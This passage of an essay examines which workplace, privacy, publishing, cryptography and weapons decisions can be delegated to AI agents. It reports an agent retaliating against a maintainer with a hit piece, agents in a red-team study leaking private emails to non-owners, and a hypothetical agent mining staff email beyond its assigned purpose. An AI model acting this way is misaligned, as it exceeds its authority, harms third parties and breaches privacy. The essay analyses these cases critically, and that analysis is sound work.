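A 60% score means the same thing in both branches, but punctual workers in the city are more than six times as likely to receive one. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved in 2016 that, outside special cases, no score can be calibrated for two groups and also balance its errors between them when their underlying rates differ. Somebody has to choose which kind of fairness matters more. Lawmakers or an employer could make that choice once, as a general rule, so it doesn't follow that a human must decide every dismissal.

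A more direct reply to Huq is that employers usually dismiss people for what they have done. A punctual worker with a 60% score can fairly object to losing a job over other people's lateness, even if the score is perfectly calibrated. But an AI agent doesn't have to rely on predictions about groups. Luna's recommendation was about one worker's attendance, and a capable agent could examine that worker's record and excuses more thoroughly than most managers would.

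Defenders of human decisions can also say that Huq compares humans and machines mainly as ways of reaching good decisions. If a worker has a right that a person answer for the dismissal, a machine's better decisions do not satisfy that right, just as better government would not make up for losing the vote. But workers do not choose their managers the way voters choose their government. Huq's argument is strongest where a mistake does serious harm and a human is likely to decide badly. For example, a worker fired by a prejudiced manager, whom an unbiased machine would have kept, has reason to resent the right that put the manager in charge.

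A worker could be entitled both to a well-tested system and to a person who can overturn its decision. These rights conflict only where the person makes the results worse, which studies of human oversight suggest can happen.

### One dismissal under three rules

Suppose the bookshop's AI agent manages an employee who has been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Door records prove it, and the handbook allows dismissal. But the employee has been taking a sick parent to hospital in the mornings, and an assistant manager had said this was fine in a conversation that the agent has no record of.

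Under the first rule, *a human decides*, so the agent sends the owner the records and a recommendation. If the owner talks to the employee, the owner learns about the promise before anyone loses a job. Even without the promise, the owner might keep the employee out of sympathy. But the rule does not guarantee that the two will talk, and an owner who dislikes the employee can use the records as an excuse to fire them.

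Under the second, *a human reviews on request*. The agent dismisses the employee, who can ask the owner to reconsider. The owner spends time only on disputed cases and has good reason to read each one. But the employee may go without wages in the meantime and has to argue against a decision that has already been made. An employee who is ashamed or misunderstands the notice may never ask.

Under the third, *an AI decides and gives reasons*, the employee receives a letter with every date, the rule and the agent's reasoning. The letter makes the missing fact easy to spot, and the agent could correct the mistake within minutes of a reply. If the agent rejects the employee's account, the employee has nobody else at the shop to ask. Courts may still hear a claim, but the employee may not have one where employment is at will.

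In August 2026, a California employer could generally use any of these rules. In the EU, an employer can use the second rule only under one of Article 22's exceptions, and the third only if a law authorizing automated decisions provides safeguards other than human review. For platform workers, the Platform Work Directive requires the first and adds a right to review. Britain generally allows the second.

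Now suppose that the agent asks employees for their side before it acts, and judges their answers better than the owner would. The employee in the example then keeps the job under all three rules. When the agent is right to dismiss someone, the first two rules still require a person to take responsibility for the decision. The second requires this only if the employee asks, which seems reasonable where there are many dismissals and the agent is very reliable. It is less reasonable in a shop with two employees, where the owner could spare an hour to talk to one of them.

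### Whose right it is, and how much of it would last

An employer has the right to choose its staff and may delegate much of that work. Where the law also gives workers rights in a dismissal, those rights limit how the employer may use its authority. They belong to the workers, so an owner who is happy to let an AI agent dismiss people cannot waive them.

In theory, workers can waive Article 22 by explicit consent, but their dependence on the employer makes that consent doubtful. The Platform Work Directive gives platform workers no such option. This protects a driver who would otherwise have to sign the right away to get work, but it also overrules one who would prefer a machine to decide. Neither law clearly makes an automated dismissal void. A breach of Article 22 can bring a fine or compensation, while national employment law usually determines whether the worker gets the job back. In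 Hohfeld's terms, the employer seems to have a duty not to delegate the decision rather than a disability, meaning a lack of legal power to delegate it.

Under the directive, a human makes the whole decision, while under Article 22's exceptions and British law, a human reviews the decision only if the worker requests it. At Andon Market, humans kept the final decision, and their questions also shaped the recommendation they were reviewing.

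Fear of errors and discrimination helped to justify both Article 22 and the directive, but neither has a clause ending its protection once AI makes better decisions than people. A reliable agent would remove that part of the justification, but the need for someone to answer for decisions would remain. That need is a good reason for a worker to demand a person with the power to reverse a dismissal. It is a weaker reason to insist that a person make every dismissal decision, and weaker still for shift schedules, where a worker usually needs a quick correction more than someone to hold responsible.

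## Access to personal data and consent to its use

The owner of the bookshop may let a human manager or an AI agent choose the stock, because that choice belongs to the owner. The owner may also have a copy of an employee's medical history in a sick note or an email, but that history is not the owner's to give away. If a new use of it needs permission, only the employee can give that permission, and neither a human nor an AI manager can give it on the employee's behalf.

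Suppose an agent runs the shop, which is now in the EU and has grown to twelve employees. The owner has told the agent only to run the shop well. The agent administers the company's email accounts, so it can open every message, and it discovers that the messages predict absences. One bookseller has told a colleague that she is starting fertility treatment and will spend most mornings at a clinic. Another has mentioned a job interview. When the agent uses this information to plan shifts, the number of uncovered shifts falls from ten a month to three.

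### Controllers, purposes and consent

Under the GDPR, the *data subject* is the person the data describes. The *controller* is whoever decides the purposes and means of processing. Processing includes almost anything done with data, even reading it. In the example, the controller is the company that owns the shop. A *processor*, such as a payroll firm, handles data on the controller's behalf. The UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) explains in its *Generative AI fifth call for evidence* that a processor may make day-to-day decisions, such as which hardware to use, but not overarching ones.

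A controller needs a legal basis for each purpose, and consent is only one of six. An employer does not need consent to use an employee's data to pay wages, for example, because the employment contract requires payment. Another basis is the controller's *legitimate interests*, unless the data subject's own interests outweigh them. The data subject therefore cannot veto every use of her data. But where a controller relies on consent, it must be a free, specific, informed and unambiguous sign of the data subject's own wishes, and she may withdraw it at any time. If the owner signed a form agreeing to the use of the bookseller's messages, the form would not count as the bookseller's consent. The owner has no power to consent for her, which Hohfeld would call a disability.

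The law also limits what a controller may do with data it already has. Under the principle of *purpose limitation*, a company that collects data for one purpose may not use them for an incompatible one, unless the data subject consents or a law allows it. Compatibility depends on how closely the purposes are connected, what data subjects would expect, how sensitive the data are and how the new use might affect those people. The shop stores email so that staff can communicate. Searching it for signs of illness has little connection to that purpose, and using health data requires a further legal justification. As with automated dismissals, the staff's consent would probably not make the search lawful.

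In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights set limits on employers reading staff messages. A company had dismissed an engineer after monitoring a work messaging account that he also used to write to his fiancée and brother. The court held that the Romanian courts had failed to protect his privacy, partly because they had not established whether the company had warned him in advance or could have used a less intrusive method. American employers have much more freedom to read mail on their own systems.

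### When the agent picks the purpose

The bookshop's owner set a broad goal, and the agent decided to use email for planning shifts, so no person chose that purpose. If a payroll firm started using its clients' data for its own purposes, the GDPR would treat the firm as the controller for that use. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, takes a similar view of an employee who uses an employer's data for private purposes. An AI agent cannot become a controller in this way, because a controller must be a person, a company or some other recognized body.

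Regulators instead hold the organization responsible. Spain's data protection agency, the AEPD, says in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026) that the controller is whoever determines the purposes and means of processing, even if the means are AI agents. Inside Privacy's *Spanish Supervisory Authority Issues Detailed Guidance on Agentic AI and GDPR Compliance* interprets this to mean that an agent can take over execution but not responsibility. The ICO agrees in *Data protection and privacy risks*, part of a January 2026 report on AI agents. It accepts that companies may not fully control what an agent does, but says they still decide whether to use one and how much risk to take.

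These positions are still provisional. According to Inside Privacy's *ICO Shares Early Views on Agentic AI Data Protection*, the ICO does not intend its report as formal guidance. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) are a consultation draft. They call for deciding case by case who is a controller, but they concern the collection of training data rather than the conduct of agents.

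The agent's developer might share responsibility. In *Spotlight on agentic AI*, the law firm Bristows notes that authorities and courts tend to treat the party that can best protect people as the controller. That will often be the developer, who can change the product for everyone. If an agent searches every mailbox it can reach by default, its developer may have had more influence over the search than a bookshop owner who clicked "connect".

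Making the company responsible gives the bookseller someone to sue, but it does not ensure that anyone there considered the purpose before the agent acted on it. The owner could try to solve this by declaring a purpose as broad as "running the business", which would cover almost anything the agent did. The ICO warns against this. Such a broad purpose would leave the agent free to choose the actual purpose, as would a vague statement of purpose for a Delaware AI company.

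A better solution is for the agent to propose a new purpose and for a human to approve it before the agent opens any mail. The ICO also tells organizations not to give an agent access to data just because the data might be useful later. But an agent that had never opened the mail would not have discovered that the mail predicts absences, and some of the people the ICO consulted wanted agents to have wide access from the start because context improves their work. Even if the owner approved the new purpose, the company would still need a legal basis for using the bookseller's data that way.

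### Contextual integrity

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's account of what is wrong with reading the mail does not depend on any country's law. People share intimate facts all the time with doctors, friends and banks, and they expect the information to move in ways that suit the setting in which they shared it. Nissenbaum calls this *contextual integrity*. In "Privacy as Contextual Integrity" (2004) and the book *Privacy in Context* (2010), she argues that privacy means this, rather than secrecy or complete control over information.

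Five features describe a flow of information, and changing any of them can make an acceptable flow unacceptable.

| Feature | The bookseller's email | The agent's use of it |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it is about | The bookseller | The bookseller |
| Sender | The bookseller | The company's email system |
| Recipient | One colleague | The agent that manages her |
| Type of information | Her treatment | Her treatment and a forecast of her absences |
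| Terms of the exchange | In confidence | Without her knowledge |

For Nissenbaum, a breach of established expectations counts against a new practice, but the practice may still be justified if it serves the values and purposes of the setting better than the old one did. The agent's schedule benefits customers, who find the shop open, and the bookseller, who gets her mornings free without having to explain why. But staff who found out would stop writing candidly to one another, and when their manager next decided on promotions, it would know who was trying for a child or looking for another job.

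The agent could also get most of the benefit by asking employees which hours they can't work, without asking for reasons. In a similar example from the AEPD, a company that wants to know whether an employee is on the guest list for an event can ask the organizer about that one person instead of downloading the whole list.

The bookseller has much the same reason to keep her medical treatment from the bookshop's agent as from a human manager, because the agent decides her hours, and perhaps her pay and promotion. One objection is that computers cannot invade privacy by sifting data because they are not sentient, as the American judge Richard Posner argued in 2005 in defence of electronic intelligence-gathering. He added that their sifting keeps most private data from human eyes. His argument is plausible for a spam filter, which only sorts the messages it reads.

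Changing expectations are a harder problem for Nissenbaum's account. If most employers let agents read staff email, employees will come to expect it, and the practice will no longer breach any established norm. Nissenbaum can reply that people should still judge the practice by the purposes of the setting. But the owner and the staff may disagree about what staff email is for, and the theory does not settle who should decide.

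### The *Agents of Chaos* experiment

The bookshop's agent uses private information too freely inside the company. Agents can also pass it to outsiders. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Agents of Chaos*. They gave six agents email accounts, file storage, lasting memory and the ability to run commands on their own virtual machines. Four agents used the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6, both since superseded. Each agent had an *owner*, who could change or revoke its permissions. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers tried to make the agents misbehave by messaging them over email and the chat service Discord. Many of the researchers were *non-owners*, who could not change or revoke the agents' permissions.

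One non-owner told an agent called Ash that he urgently needed some emails. Ash gave him the senders and subjects of 124 messages, most of them unrelated to him, and then the full text of nine unrelated ones. Another agent, Jarvis, managed the mailbox of a fictional owner, Danny, in which the researchers had planted sensitive details. Jarvis refused to give a non-owner the social security number contained in an email, but when asked for the whole email, it disclosed the number along with bank and medical details. A third agent, Doug, treated a request to meet its owner as suspicious and refused to arrange it, but revealed the owner's private email address in the process.

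Ash also made a mistake while trying to protect a secret. A researcher who was not its owner sent it a made-up password in confidence and later pressed it to delete the email. Ash had no tool for deleting a single message, so it wiped its own email setup. The owner could no longer use the account, and the message remained on the provider's server.

The experiment shows that such failures happen, but not how often, because the researchers were looking for weaknesses rather than sampling ordinary use. The agents also resisted some attacks. Ash rejected more than fourteen attempts to give it hidden instructions, and Jarvis refused to change Danny's bank details.

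Better models would fix some of these failures. On the study's website, Shapira (2026) distinguishes them from design failures, such as an agent trusting an online document that a stranger can edit. Engineers can reduce design failures by limiting what an agent can do. The AEPD recommends a "rule of 2", under which an agent may have at most two of three abilities without human supervision: taking in unchecked messages, reading sensitive data and acting automatically. The agents in the experiment had all three abilities.

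These are all capability problems. Suppose engineers solve them, so that Jarvis can always tell who is asking, what a message reveals and what will follow from sharing it. If an insurer then asks for Danny's medical details, and Jarvis correctly predicts that sending them would halve his premium, Jarvis still needs Danny's permission. Danny could give it in advance by telling Jarvis to share whatever lowers his bills.

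That instruction would not cover everything in the mailbox. One of the emails Jarvis disclosed contained a personal secret about Natalie, another participant. Danny's permission to share his own details would not extend to hers. An agent with excellent discretion would notice this and either ask Natalie or withhold the email.

### Letting a personal agent consent

The bookseller might want her own agent to answer requests for her data. The GDPR does not expressly say whether an adult may appoint someone else to consent for her, let alone software.

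The best argument for letting an AI agent consent on a person's behalf is that people exercise the right badly themselves. According to the ICO's *Innovation opportunities*, two in five UK adults admit they never read cookie policies or settings. Someone who clicks "accept" on every website is consenting without considering the terms. An agent could read each policy and compare it with the user's preferences, and the ICO would welcome one that protects people's data more carefully than they do. People already delegate more important decisions, such as the sale of a house under a power of attorney, and parents consent to online services for young children. California also requires many businesses to obey a browser signal that tells them not to sell the user's data.

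However, the browser signal can only be used to refuse, and agreeing is riskier. After a mistaken refusal, the user may lose a discount, but she can usually change her mind. If an agent agrees by mistake, she can withdraw consent but may not be able to retrieve data that a company has already passed on. The AEPD warns that an agent might consent or enter into a contract merely to get access to a service such as news, and advises against letting agents give consent automatically without some control.

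Predicting that someone would agree is also different from having her agreement. Doctors may act on an unconscious patient's likely wishes because they cannot ask, but they have to ask a conscious patient even if they are sure of the answer. An agent that predicts the bookseller's choices with 99% accuracy is like a doctor with a conscious patient, since it could send her a message. She might reply that she already answered by telling the agent to use its judgment. That is fair for cookies, but it is hard to call her consent specific and informed if she has never heard of the company or its plans for her data.

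She also cannot be sure that her agent acts only for her, because its supplier may want the data. In its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (4 December 2026), Ireland's Data Protection Commission announced that several technology companies had planned to train AI models on private messages extracted through agents and similar tools. They dropped the plans after the regulator intervened. The statement also discusses people who write to someone with such an agent and probably do not know that it can read their messages. The bookseller cannot consent for them either. In *Asistentes y agentes de IA*, a leaflet for the public, the AEPD tells users to ask, before delegating a task, whether it affects anyone else.

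Delegation is most justified when the agent carries out a choice the person has already made. If the bookseller tells it to refuse all advertising and to give her address to shops that deliver to her, the agent is applying her decision. The AEPD suggests letting people set such limits by type of data, use and recipient. Requests outside the limits would go to her. Europa Press' *AEPD insta a no dar autorizaciones permanentes a agentes de IA* (2026) reports that the agency advises against giving agents permanent authorizations, so she should also revisit these limits.

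### What the data subject keeps

The right belongs to the person the data describe, and a single email may describe several people. Each can agree to a use of their own data but cannot permanently give up the underlying rights. According to the preamble of the EU's Data Governance Act of 2022, data subjects cannot waive their rights under the GDPR, so a contract in which the bookseller promised never to withdraw consent would not bind her.

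How much control an employee has over the use of her data depends on the company's legal basis for using it. If the company relies on consent, she decides. If it relies on legitimate interests, she can only object, and the company may override her objection if it shows compelling grounds. If a law requires the company to report her wages to the tax office, she cannot refuse. Within these limits, the company chooses what to use the data for, and it should have a person make that choice.

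If an AI could be trusted not to leak data, there would be one less reason to restrict its access. Some people the ICO consulted expect users to share more of their data with an agent once it has proved reliable, which is sensible when the data are their own. The company would still need a legal basis for using the bookseller's data, and her own consent where that is the basis. Purpose limitation might matter more, because a better agent could infer her treatment from a few months of swapped shifts without opening an email. Restricting access to her mailbox would then do little to protect her, and she would have to rely on rules about what the company may infer and use.

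## Decisions to publish

Suppose the bookshop's agent writes a monthly newsletter for 4,000 customers, and one issue accuses a distributor of selling pirated textbooks. The owner could return extra copies of a novel if the agent ordered too many, but cannot take back an accusation that thousands of people have read, and a correction will reach only some of them. The newsletter also goes out in the shop's name, so customers will treat the accusation as the shop's own. The distributor, who agreed to none of this, may lose business even if the accusation is false.

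The owner might want a person to approve each issue for any of three reasons. The person could supply *judgment* by checking whether the accusation is true and worth printing. They could bear *liability*, so that the distributor has someone to sue. Or they might have *standing to speak*, the authority to say something in the shop's name. An AI agent could take over the judgment by getting better at it, but more skill would not give it money to pay damages or the authority to speak in the shop's name.

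### Authorship of research papers

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, several research papers listed it as an author. The journal *Nature* ruled in January 2023 that no language model could be one, because authors are accountable for their work. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose recommendations many medical journals follow, adopted a similar rule that May. The committee already required every author to:

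1. contribute substantially to the design of the work, or to acquiring, analysing or interpreting its data
2. draft the paper or review it critically
3. approve the final version
4. agree to be accountable for all aspects of the work

An AI agent can design a study, analyse the data and draft the paper, but the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) excludes AI from authorship because it cannot be responsible for the paper's accuracy, integrity and originality. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals, said in 2023 that an AI is not a legal entity, so it cannot declare a conflict of interest or manage a copyright licence.

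Some publishers word the rule against AI authorship as if it might be temporary. *Top 100 Publishers' Author Guidelines on Generative Artificial Intelligence* reports that Springer says language models do not "currently" satisfy its criteria for authorship. But Springer's reason is that accountability cannot apply to a language model. That would still be true if models wrote better papers, because they would have no career to lose over a fraudulent one.

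Journals have relaxed their rules on using AI much more than their rules on authorship. *Science* at first banned both AI-written text and AI authors. By the end of 2023 it allowed the text if authors disclosed it, but still banned AI authors. In January, ICMJE (2026) gave AI its own section in its recommendations, with separate parts for authors, reviewers and editors. The recommendations still don't allow AI to be an author, and they hold the people who use it responsible for the result. A Chilean university's journal policy, USACH's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, follows ICMJE and makes human authors fully responsible for everything a chatbot contributes, including any plagiarism.

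These rules work better for a paper that a scientist wrote with some help from AI than for one that agents produced almost alone. In 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI submitted three papers written entirely by its AI Scientist system to a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference. Reviewers scored one highly enough for acceptance, and Sakana withdrew it, as agreed with the organizers beforehand.

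Under ICMJE's conditions, a paper produced mostly by AI agents might have no eligible author. The AI cannot be accountable, and a researcher who only read and approved the result has not contributed substantially. Adding that researcher's name would be *guest authorship*, which journals forbid. But someone who chose the question and interpreted the results could qualify, so a journal can publish work done mostly by agents if a person did enough of it, though ICMJE sets no minimum percentage.

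Agents4Science, a conference that Stanford researchers organized in October 2025, took the opposite approach and required an AI to be the first author of every paper. A byline normally gives credit and identifies who answers for the work, but the conference used it mainly for credit.

When a scientist dies before publication, journals already separate credit from responsibility by letting the dead author keep the credit while the surviving authors answer for the paper. "When Authorship Fails" (1997), by Drummond Rennie, Veronica Yank and Linda Emanuel, proposed doing this for all papers. Journals would list *contributors* with what each one did, and name *guarantors* who vouch for the whole paper. Under that system a journal could honestly list an AI agent as a contributor, as long as a person was the guarantor.

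The claim to a human guarantor belongs mainly to readers and to researchers who build on the paper, so its authors cannot waive it, although a journal or conference can choose other rules. The human author still fully decides whether to publish, because they can refuse to approve the final version. If AI could do and check research better than any scientist, journals would have little reason to require a substantial human contribution, but they would still have reason to require a guarantor who can lose a job or reputation over the paper. Journals therefore need a person mostly for liability, in a broad sense that seldom involves a court.

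### Editorial responsibility under Article 50(4)

The EU's AI Act lets publishers print text that no human wrote, but Article 50(4) requires a label on AI-generated or AI-altered text that a *deployer* publishes to inform the public on matters of public interest. The deployer is whoever uses an AI system under their own authority, and they must add the label unless the text has undergone human review or editorial control and a "natural or legal person" holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. The article has applied since 2 August 2026, and a breach can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

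Guidelines that the European Commission (2026) issued in July make the exemption harder to use. The law firm Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act update* explains that the human review must be substantive, and that the exemption ends if AI materially changes the text after a person has signed it off. The guidelines also define public interest broadly, covering topics from politics and public health to financial and scientific developments open to debate.

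According to Greenberg Traurig's *Deepfakes, chatbots, AI-generated text*, an earlier draft of the guidelines limited the duty by treating text as published only if an indefinite and relatively large number of readers could see it, which leaves out private messages and internal documents. Mondaq's *Article 50 EU AI Act* adds that people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes do not have a deployer's duties.

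DLA Piper (2026) gives the example of a financial firm that publishes AI-written market commentary without substantive editorial review. The table shows how the answer changes with the facts.

| Text written by AI | Label? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Market commentary on the firm's website | Yes | No human reviewed it |
| The same commentary, after an editor checks it and the firm takes responsibility | No | The firm meets both conditions |
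| The checked commentary, after an agent changes its forecast | Yes | AI changed it materially after sign-off |
| A memo to the firm's staff | No | The firm has not published it |
| A hobbyist's blog about local politics | Probably not | The use is personal |

The exemption requires a human reviewer, but liability need not fall on a human, since a company can hold editorial responsibility. Even a company managed by an AI agent, like those in Delaware's draft law, could apparently hold it, though it would still need a human reviewer.

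The firm can also publish without a reviewer if it prints the label, so Article 50(4) does not reserve the decision to publish for a human. It gives readers a right to know when nobody has reviewed a text, and the publisher cannot waive that right for them. If there is a reviewer, that person needs enough authority to correct the text or stop its publication. If AI became better than editors at checking facts, readers would have less reason to trust a reviewed text over a labelled one. They might still want to know whom to complain to, but Article 50(4) does not require the label to name anyone.

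### An agent's attack on Scott Shambaugh

A label also does little to help a person whom the text attacks. Scott Shambaugh, an engineer, volunteers as a maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used Python package for drawing charts. In February 2026 he rejected a small code change that an AI agent had submitted under the name MJ Rathbun. The Decoder's *Developer targeted by AI hit piece warns society cannot handle AI agents* reports that the agent then searched his past contributions and published a post on its own blog that used them to portray him as a hypocrite and accused him of selfishness.

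In a follow-up post, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh explains why he rejected the code. Matplotlib requires a human to take part in new contributions, partly to spare its volunteers work, and he had set this task aside for beginners. He had spent longer describing and testing it than making the change himself would have taken. The maintainers later decided the improvement was too fragile to use, but a flawless version would not have met his main objection, because the task existed to teach people.

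Shambaugh's impression was that about a quarter of the comments he saw took the agent's side, usually where someone had linked directly to its post. This suggests that the attack persuaded some readers. The news site Ars Technica then covered the story and attributed quotations to Shambaugh that he had never written. It withdrew the article and admitted that AI had fabricated the quotations.

Nobody claimed the agent at first. Its operator then came forward anonymously, according to a later post by Shambaugh, copied on Longterm Wiki. The operator called the agent a social experiment to see whether it could contribute to scientific software. The agent had used models from several providers, so that no single company could see everything it was doing. The operator did not explain why the agent kept running for six days after the attack.

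Shambaugh did not know whether a person had told the agent to attack him. The agent ran on OpenClaw, software that gives each agent a "soul" document describing its personality, which the agent can edit. He thought instructions to be helpful and have opinions might have led it to retaliate on its own, and he argued that the danger was much the same either way. That is reasonable as a claim about the harm to him, but who decided to publish depends on whether the operator ordered the attack. An operator who ordered it made that decision, while one who merely left the agent running let the agent decide.

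Better judgment would have prevented the attack. Shambaugh notes that ChatGPT and Claude would refuse to write such a piece if someone asked through their websites. But judgment also failed at Ars Technica, where people were in charge. Shambaugh could demand a correction from Ars Technica and get one because it had a name and editors, but he could not identify anyone to ask, or sue, over the agent's post.

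Article 50(4) would probably not have helped. It did not yet apply in February, the operator might have qualified as a private user, and readers would have learned from a label only that an AI wrote the post.

The decision to publish belongs to the agent's operator, as publisher. Shambaugh has no right to approve what others write about him, although privacy law may protect some of the facts. If the accusations are false and damaging, he has a claim to a remedy, and the operator cannot waive it. Suppose a much better agent had published accurate and fair criticism of him. English and American defamation law generally lets a publisher defend itself by proving that what it published is true, and it is hard to see why he should have a stronger claim against software than against a journalist. He could still reasonably expect to be able to find the person or company behind the agent.

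### Cryptographic weaknesses found by unreleased models

An accurate publication can also be dangerous if it teaches attackers how to break something. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) jointly announced that each company, while testing unreleased models, had independently discovered flaws in some of the cryptographic methods on which internet security depends. The flaws are mathematical, so no single software company can repair them for everyone. They do not affect the US government's *post-quantum* standards, which cryptographers designed to withstand quantum computers. Anthropic and OpenAI see no immediate threat to the public.

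The statement does not name the algorithms, and the companies are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They reported the weaknesses to the US government before telling the public, and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the government and the AI companies had been talking privately since the summer.

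Anthropic had been much more open in July. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither attack affected a system in use, so publishing them put nobody's data at immediate risk.

Deciding what is safe to publish and establishing that a finding is correct both take expert judgment. A post on the cryptographer Matthew Green's blog, *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), explains that anyone can check the HAWK attack by running the code. A computer can also check a formal proof of the AES result, but a human expert often has to confirm that the theorem is the right one. This reason for involving people depends on what AI can't yet do, so it may not last long.

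The US National Security Agency (NSA), which both breaks codes and protects sensitive government systems, wanted more than a say over publication. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report, cites two people familiar with the matter who said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused AI-powered cryptography research at the agency's request. VandeHei was less sure that all of them had complied. The agency was also considering three further restrictions:

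- security clearances for people in the AI industry who do sensitive cryptography work
- a first look for the NSA at significant findings
- limits on customers' ability to use AI to find weaknesses

Reuters could not determine whether these would be formal requirements.

### Goldwasser's case against slowing research

Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT professor who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing research. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that people should trust a cryptographic system because it has survived determined attacks, so someone has to attempt those attacks. Goldwasser also doubts that mathematical discoveries can stay inside one country or a few laboratories, so a pause would not stop adversaries from making them. The article discloses that she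 co-founded a company that sells encryption products.

History supports her second point. Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, devised a form of public-key encryption in 1973, and the agency kept it secret. Three researchers at MIT independently discovered essentially the same method and announced it in 1977. Anthropic and OpenAI likewise found their weaknesses separately, and both say they did so in recent months.

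The best argument for a pause is that nobody can steal a discovery before it is made. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials feared China might steal the companies' work. A pause could therefore gain time, even if it could not keep a weakness secret for good.

But the pause may not give organizations enough time. One of Reuters' sources said it had already set Anthropic back nearly two months, and cited estimates that Chinese models were only 90 days behind American ones. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish moving their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027, and many organizations will be slower. A rival that kept working could find the weaknesses before organizations had finished the move, while American researchers would know less about what to defend. On this evidence, Goldwasser has the stronger case on research. Withholding the methods while organizations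 replace their cryptography is easier to justify than pausing the research.

### Who may decide what stays secret

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that the government was right to claim the decision about "who sees what when" because it had such a strong interest in encryption. This is an argument from standing, since he did not say that officials would judge the mathematics better than OpenAI. But a strong interest does not by itself give anyone authority. Banks, hospitals and foreign governments also depend on the cryptography, and the NSA's interests conflict, because a weakness that endangers Americans may also help it read other countries' messages.

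American courts have been reluctant to let officials decide in advance what cryptographers may publish. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals panel held that the government violated freedom of speech by requiring the mathematician Daniel Bernstein to get a licence before posting encryption code online. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules, so the question remains partly open.

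A company normally has the right to publish its own findings and may choose to withhold them, as Anthropic and OpenAI did. But it cannot waive the public's claim to protection from a disclosure that would expose everyone's bank details. A legislature could act on that claim by letting officials review dangerous details or temporarily block their publication. A private request from an intelligence agency is a weaker basis for restricting publication, because the public cannot see the terms or vote on them.

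A better AI could estimate how quickly attackers would exploit a weakness in a cryptographic algorithm and how long organizations would need to replace the algorithm. Those estimates might show when publication would do the least harm overall, but not whether American agencies should learn of the weakness months before a hospital in India that uses the same algorithm, because that is a choice about whose safety comes first.

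### Companies that speak without a human author

No individual signed the joint statement on cryptography. *The Economist* prints most of its articles without bylines, and ministers write the speech that the British monarch reads to open Parliament. If a company can already speak without an individual human author, objecting when an AI agent speaks for it may seem arbitrary.

These examples do show that a person need not write the words. A politician who reads out a speechwriter's text still makes the promises in it, because the politician has the authority to make them and adopts the text. Someone with authority at each of Anthropic and OpenAI presumably adopted the joint statement in the same way. The rules for scientific papers are stricter. The ICMJE allows a research group to be listed as an author, but individual members must still take responsibility for the paper.

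A company can let software answer customers without anyone approving each answer. Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer, Jake Moffatt, that he could apply for a bereavement discount after his trip. The airline refused to pay and suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia rejected that argument and ordered the airline to compensate him. Air Canada had in effect authorized the chatbot to speak for it, but remained liable for what the chatbot said.

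Readers may also value what an AI writes, regardless of who has the right to publish it. The US Supreme Court reasoned in *First National Bank of Boston v. Bellotti* (1978) that speech can inform the public whether or not it comes from a corporation. This reasoning supports letting people read an AI's findings but does not give the AI a right to publish them.

The objection therefore holds when a company speaks only for itself and takes responsibility for what it says. The bookshop's owner may let the agent send the newsletter unread in the shop's name, but not in the name of an employee who has not agreed. The distributor could sue the shop whether or not the owner had read the newsletter, so a prudent owner would still read any issue that accuses someone.

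## The use of force and meaningful human control

An army that kills the wrong person cannot correct its mistake the way a publisher can correct a false accusation. Campaigners and diplomats have argued for more than a decade about which decisions to use force may be left to machines. Much of that argument concerns *meaningful human control*, the requirement that humans control a weapon's critical actions in practice and not just formally.

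### Where the phrase came from

The phrase "meaningful human control" entered the debate in April 2013 through *Killer Robots*, a paper by Article 36, a British campaign group named after the treaty article that requires states to review the legality of new weapons. *Killer Robots* responded to a 2011 document in which Britain's Ministry of Defence considered drones that report targets to a supervisor. The ministry thought that letting such a drone fire on its own would be "only a small technical step", and entirely legal if the system properly applied the law of war. That law includes *distinction*, which allows attacks only on military targets, and *proportionality*, which forbids attacks that would do excessive harm to civilians compared with the expected military advantage. The ministry admitted that both rules would be difficult for machines to apply, but expected good enough AI in less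 than 15 years.

Article 36 objected that the ministry had mistaken a moral judgment for a software problem. No formula gives the number of civilian deaths that would be too many for the destruction of a bridge. The law leaves that judgment to people, and it gets its authority from people who keep choosing to obey it when they could do otherwise. A machine that cannot disobey makes no such choice, and nobody would want to deploy one that could. The group's case therefore never rested on accuracy alone. It asked for three things in every individual attack:

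1. *Information.* The operator and planners know enough about the area, the target, the mission and the weapon's effects.
2. *Action.* A human operator takes a positive step to start the attack.
3. *Accountability.* The people who assess the information and carry out the attack answer for the outcome.

Meaningful human control was a central theme of UN talks on autonomous weapons by 2014, according to *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025), but it still has no agreed definition. States could accept the phrase because hardly any government wanted to defend weapons outside human control, and each could decide how much control was enough. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, noted that people had also begun to drop the words "over individual attacks" from the end of the phrase. Suppose a soldier launches a drone to search a valley for six hours and destroy any tank it finds.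 The soldier has some control over the weapon, having chosen the place, time and type of target, but takes no separate step to start each attack.

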